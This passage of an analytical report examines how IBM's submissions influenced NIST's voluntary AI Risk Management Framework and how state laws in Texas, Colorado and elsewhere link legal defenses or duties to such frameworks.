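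NIST rejected IBM's request on societal risk in general. Its second draft described the framework as a means of managing "both enterprise and societal risks". Version 1.0 lists communities, society, the environment and the planet among the possible victims of harm, and one category of its map function calls on organizations to characterize impacts on society. The lifecycle diagram has "People & Planet" at its center. NIST uses this heading for a separate audience, including advocacy groups and affected communities, whose role is to inform the organizations that manage the risks.

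### Who sets the limits

IBM supported NIST's decision not to prescribe how much risk is acceptable. In the initial draft, NIST wrote that policies and norms "should" set risk thresholds, and that system owners, organizations, industries, communities or regulators could establish them. From the second draft on, NIST wrote only that such policies and norms "can" influence risk tolerance. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework while using the same software to prioritize emergency patients, even if one tolerated a missed emergency in every 1,000 cases and the other only one in 10,000.

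Schuett and Anderljung found the discussion of thresholds too vague and asked for a few examples, but NIST gave no numerical ones. In version 1.0, NIST tells organizations in sectors without their own rules to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, and admits that the framework may not yet be usable in some contexts where nobody has settled how much risk to tolerate.

The instruction to stop work limits this freedom, since it implies that some risks are unacceptable no matter how much risk an organization is willing to take. But NIST gives no test for when a risk is catastrophic, so the organization that wants to release the system also decides whether it must stop.

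### What users should know

IBM told NIST that it preferred transparency to "restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements". It asked NIST to cover information about whether and when users are dealing with AI and how the output of their interactions will be used. For example, a job applicant interviewed by a chatbot would learn that she is talking to software and that a recruiter will use its score to decide whom to invite.

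NIST met these requests only in part. Version 1.0 defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to those who interact with it, "regardless of whether they are even aware that they are doing so". This covers people who do not know they are dealing with AI, but it does not call for the employer to inform them. An applicant who thinks the chatbot is a person has no reason to look for information about it.

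A subcategory of the map function calls for organizations to document how people may use and oversee an AI system's output. NIST intends this record to help "relevant AI actors" make decisions. For example, an employer could document exactly how a recruiter will use an applicant's score and never show the applicant that record.

IBM supported transparency, but in 2021 it told NIST that transparency does not require companies to reveal source code, trade secrets or other intellectual property. After the second draft, NIST added a sentence to version 1.0 saying that measures for transparency and accountability should take into account "the need to safeguard proprietary information". This is weaker than IBM's position, because a company must consider its secrets but cannot treat them as automatically exempt. An outside auditor looking for the cause of a biased score might need the source code,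 although the job applicant does not need it to understand how an employer will use her interview.

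## Voluntary use of the framework

NIST made the framework voluntary because Congress had asked for that in the 2020 act, not to satisfy IBM. NIST had accepted the request before IBM wrote its first filing. In its roadmap for the framework, NIST still cites the act as the reason for offering a "voluntary resource".

IBM did not argue for voluntary use in either filing. In 2021, it praised "soft law" and asked NIST to keep enforcement out of "governance", but this was advice on what NIST should study and discuss. In 2022, IBM said it preferred transparency to "restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements", a preference about what rules contain. A legislature could satisfy it with a binding law that requires employers to tell job applicants about their software but does not restrict its use.

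In its 2021 filing, IBM also repeated its earlier recommendation that bias testing should be compulsory for certain high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement, and that companies should keep monitoring and retesting them. This suggests that IBM did not oppose all binding rules. But its silence on voluntary use doesn't mean that it wanted a mandatory framework, since NIST had no power to write one.

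### Duties and a safe harbor

In its 2020 paper on precision regulation, IBM argued that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". It wanted companies' duties to increase with the risk of each use of AI. It cited survey results in which about two-thirds of Americans and nearly three in four Europeans favored regulations such as risk assessments and bias testing before deployment.

In the same paper, IBM asked governments to encourage companies to adopt recognized standards and certification voluntarily. One possible reward was a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. IBM proposed "various levels" of protection, depending on whether and how a company follows the standards and certifies that it does. It did not specify whether the protection would cover government fines, claims by injured people, or both.

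IBM proposed combining legal duties with voluntary standards. For example, a law could require lenders to test their loan models for bias but let each choose its method. A lender that followed a recognized standard could face a smaller penalty if some bias went undetected. This safe harbor depends on the legal duty, because a company that faces no liability gains nothing from protection against it. NIST could supply only the standard, so the AI RMF alone provides only part of what IBM proposed.

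A safe harbor can also weaken the duty if the standard is too easy to meet. Certification would help prevent that, but it is unclear what an auditor would certify under the AI RMF, because the framework has no pass mark and each organization sets its own risk tolerance.

### The Texas defense

Texas has enacted a limited version of the idea. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can sue, although licensing agencies can add sanctions afterwards. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

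A court may not find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in one of these ways:

1. Feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred.
2. Testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.
3. Following guidelines set by state agencies.
4. An internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk.

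The Generative AI Profile is NIST's 2024 adaptation of the AI RMF for systems that generate content such as text and images. The Texas law does not name the AI RMF itself, but the framework should qualify as nationally recognized.

Suppose a staffing company's internal review finds that one team deliberately set its hiring software to reject applicants over 50. Under the Texas law, the company has a defense if it substantially complies with the profile. This clause does not help if the company complies but never finds the problem. If the company learns of the problem from a rejected applicant's complaint, it can rely on that feedback without following any framework. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, makes the protection sound broader than it is by describing the law as giving a defense to companies that comply with the AI RMF.

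The defense may not matter much in practice. Most of the prohibitions, including the one on discrimination, require intent, so few companies will discover violations they did not already know about. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law does not define substantial compliance or require certification, so a court would have to decide how much of the profile a company must follow.

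The investigative powers in Texas's AI law could give companies a better reason to use NIST's framework. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, pointed out that the law punishes only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's training data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. A company that had followed the AI RMF would already have documented much of this.

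### Colorado and other states

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closer to IBM's combination of duties and rewards. It would have required companies deploying high-risk systems to run a risk management program aligned with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a deployer could use such a program to show reasonable care. The act also offered developers and deployers an affirmative defense, which a defendant has to prove, for complying with one of these frameworks.

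That act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the affirmative defenses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of the defenses matters less because companies need them less when their obligations are clearer. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

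The replacement relies mainly on disclosure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. It must also offer human review where commercially reasonable, but it need not reveal trade secrets. These duties are binding, but they are closer to IBM's stated preference for transparency than the 2024 act was.

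Of the five states Fryc compares, only Texas still has a defense linked to frameworks like NIST's. California and New York require certain AI developers to disclose how they use recognized standards, and Montana requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management framework that takes such standards into account, but none of these requirements is a safe harbor.

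Other states were considering safe harbors when Fryc wrote in 2026. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system and send the attorney general a data sheet covering its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A deployer would only have to adopt a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. A bill in Washington State would presume that a company following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 complies with the law.

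A company might benefit from following the framework even without such a law. Fryc argues that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF to decide what counts as reasonable care, but the evidence for this is weaker than the claim. The two decisions Fryc quotes on the standard of care date from 2000 and 2012, long before the AI RMF existed. They show that courts accept industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence, and a court could well treat the AI RMF the same way.

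### The case for and against voluntary frameworks

The best argument for a voluntary framework is that it can adapt to different uses and to new technology. In a statement published by NIST, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that AI risk management depends heavily on context, and that the framework gives organizations enough detail to build their own approaches. A hospital and a bank can start from the same text without waiting for a legislature to write rules for each. Fryc adds that AI changes faster than legislation, and that no company can plan for every detail of the laws of 50 states. One well-documented program may earn some good faith from regulators in every state.

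There is some evidence that organizations will use such a framework voluntarily. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, told NIST that it had used ideas from the drafts to build its own method for auditing systems such as credit scoring and tenant screening. The software company Workday described to NIST how it had been using the framework. However, both organizations chose to publicize their support, so their examples are weak evidence of how the average company behaves.

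The main argument against relying on voluntary frameworks is that the companies most likely to cause harm may have the least reason to adopt them. NIST says that the framework's success "depends upon its widespread use", but it cannot require anyone to use it. If a lender saves money by skipping bias tests and the harm falls on rejected applicants, a voluntary framework does not change the lender's incentive to skip them. IBM's own call in 2020 to move from principles to policy supports the same argument.

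No one has shown that following the framework makes AI systems safer. In version 1.0, NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to "future NIST activities" (NIST, *Effectiveness of the AI RMF*, 2023). Older product liability cases show that a company can follow its industry's standards and still behave badly. Fryc cites one manufacturer that met the standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons, and another that knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn customers.

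Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a company is keeping its word. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models the month before but had not published it. The AI RMF is public, but companies do not have to publish how they apply it. They may also have legal reasons to say little. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

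On balance, voluntary frameworks work better as a way to meet legal duties than as a replacement for them. The flexibility their supporters value is mostly the freedom to choose methods, and a law can require a result while leaving companies that choice. IBM took roughly this position in 2020.

### IBM's endorsement and later conduct

When NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, IBM and other organizations sent statements of support. IBM applauded the framework, said it was happy to have contributed, and promised to help promote it as "best-in-class practices" for companies that develop or deploy AI. IBM called these companies "developers" and "deployers" in its statement, although nine months earlier it had asked NIST to call them providers and owners.

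IBM did not mention in the statement that the framework was voluntary, but other organizations did. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, praised NIST for aiming at a framework that was "flexible, voluntary, and pro-innovation", and ITI called it a "critical voluntary, flexible tool". IBM also said nothing about its own use of the framework, whereas Google said its AI governance program was aligned with NIST's approach.

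IBM's only known promotion of the framework is a recorded message, NIST's *Video Statement by IBM's Kush Varshney*, which NIST links to from its endorsements page. There is no evidence either way on whether IBM follows the framework internally.

No profile by IBM has been found either. In April 2022, IBM welcomed NIST's invitation to contribute profiles and wrote that it "looks forward to offering such a contribution in the future", but it gave no date. On its main page for the framework, NIST lists the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 and a concept note of April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, both its own work. But NIST collects examples from other organizations on a separate page, so IBM's absence from the main page is weak evidence that it never produced a profile.

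### The revision of version 1.0

The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that carries a notice about the update. The instruction does not concern voluntary use. NIST had always planned to review the framework regularly, and it has not said whether it will make other changes at the same time.

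In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress" and gave no publication date. The framework has kept its name so far. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" after its last update on 30 September 2026.

NIST mentions no comments on the revision from IBM or anyone else in its notices, and no public statement by IBM about it is known. In 2021, IBM proposed disclosing how demographically diverse the training data is, as an example of useful reporting to the users of an AI system. That suggestion touches on a subject that the White House wants removed. A lender could need this information to judge whether a model will work for all its applicants, regardless of the terms NIST uses for it.
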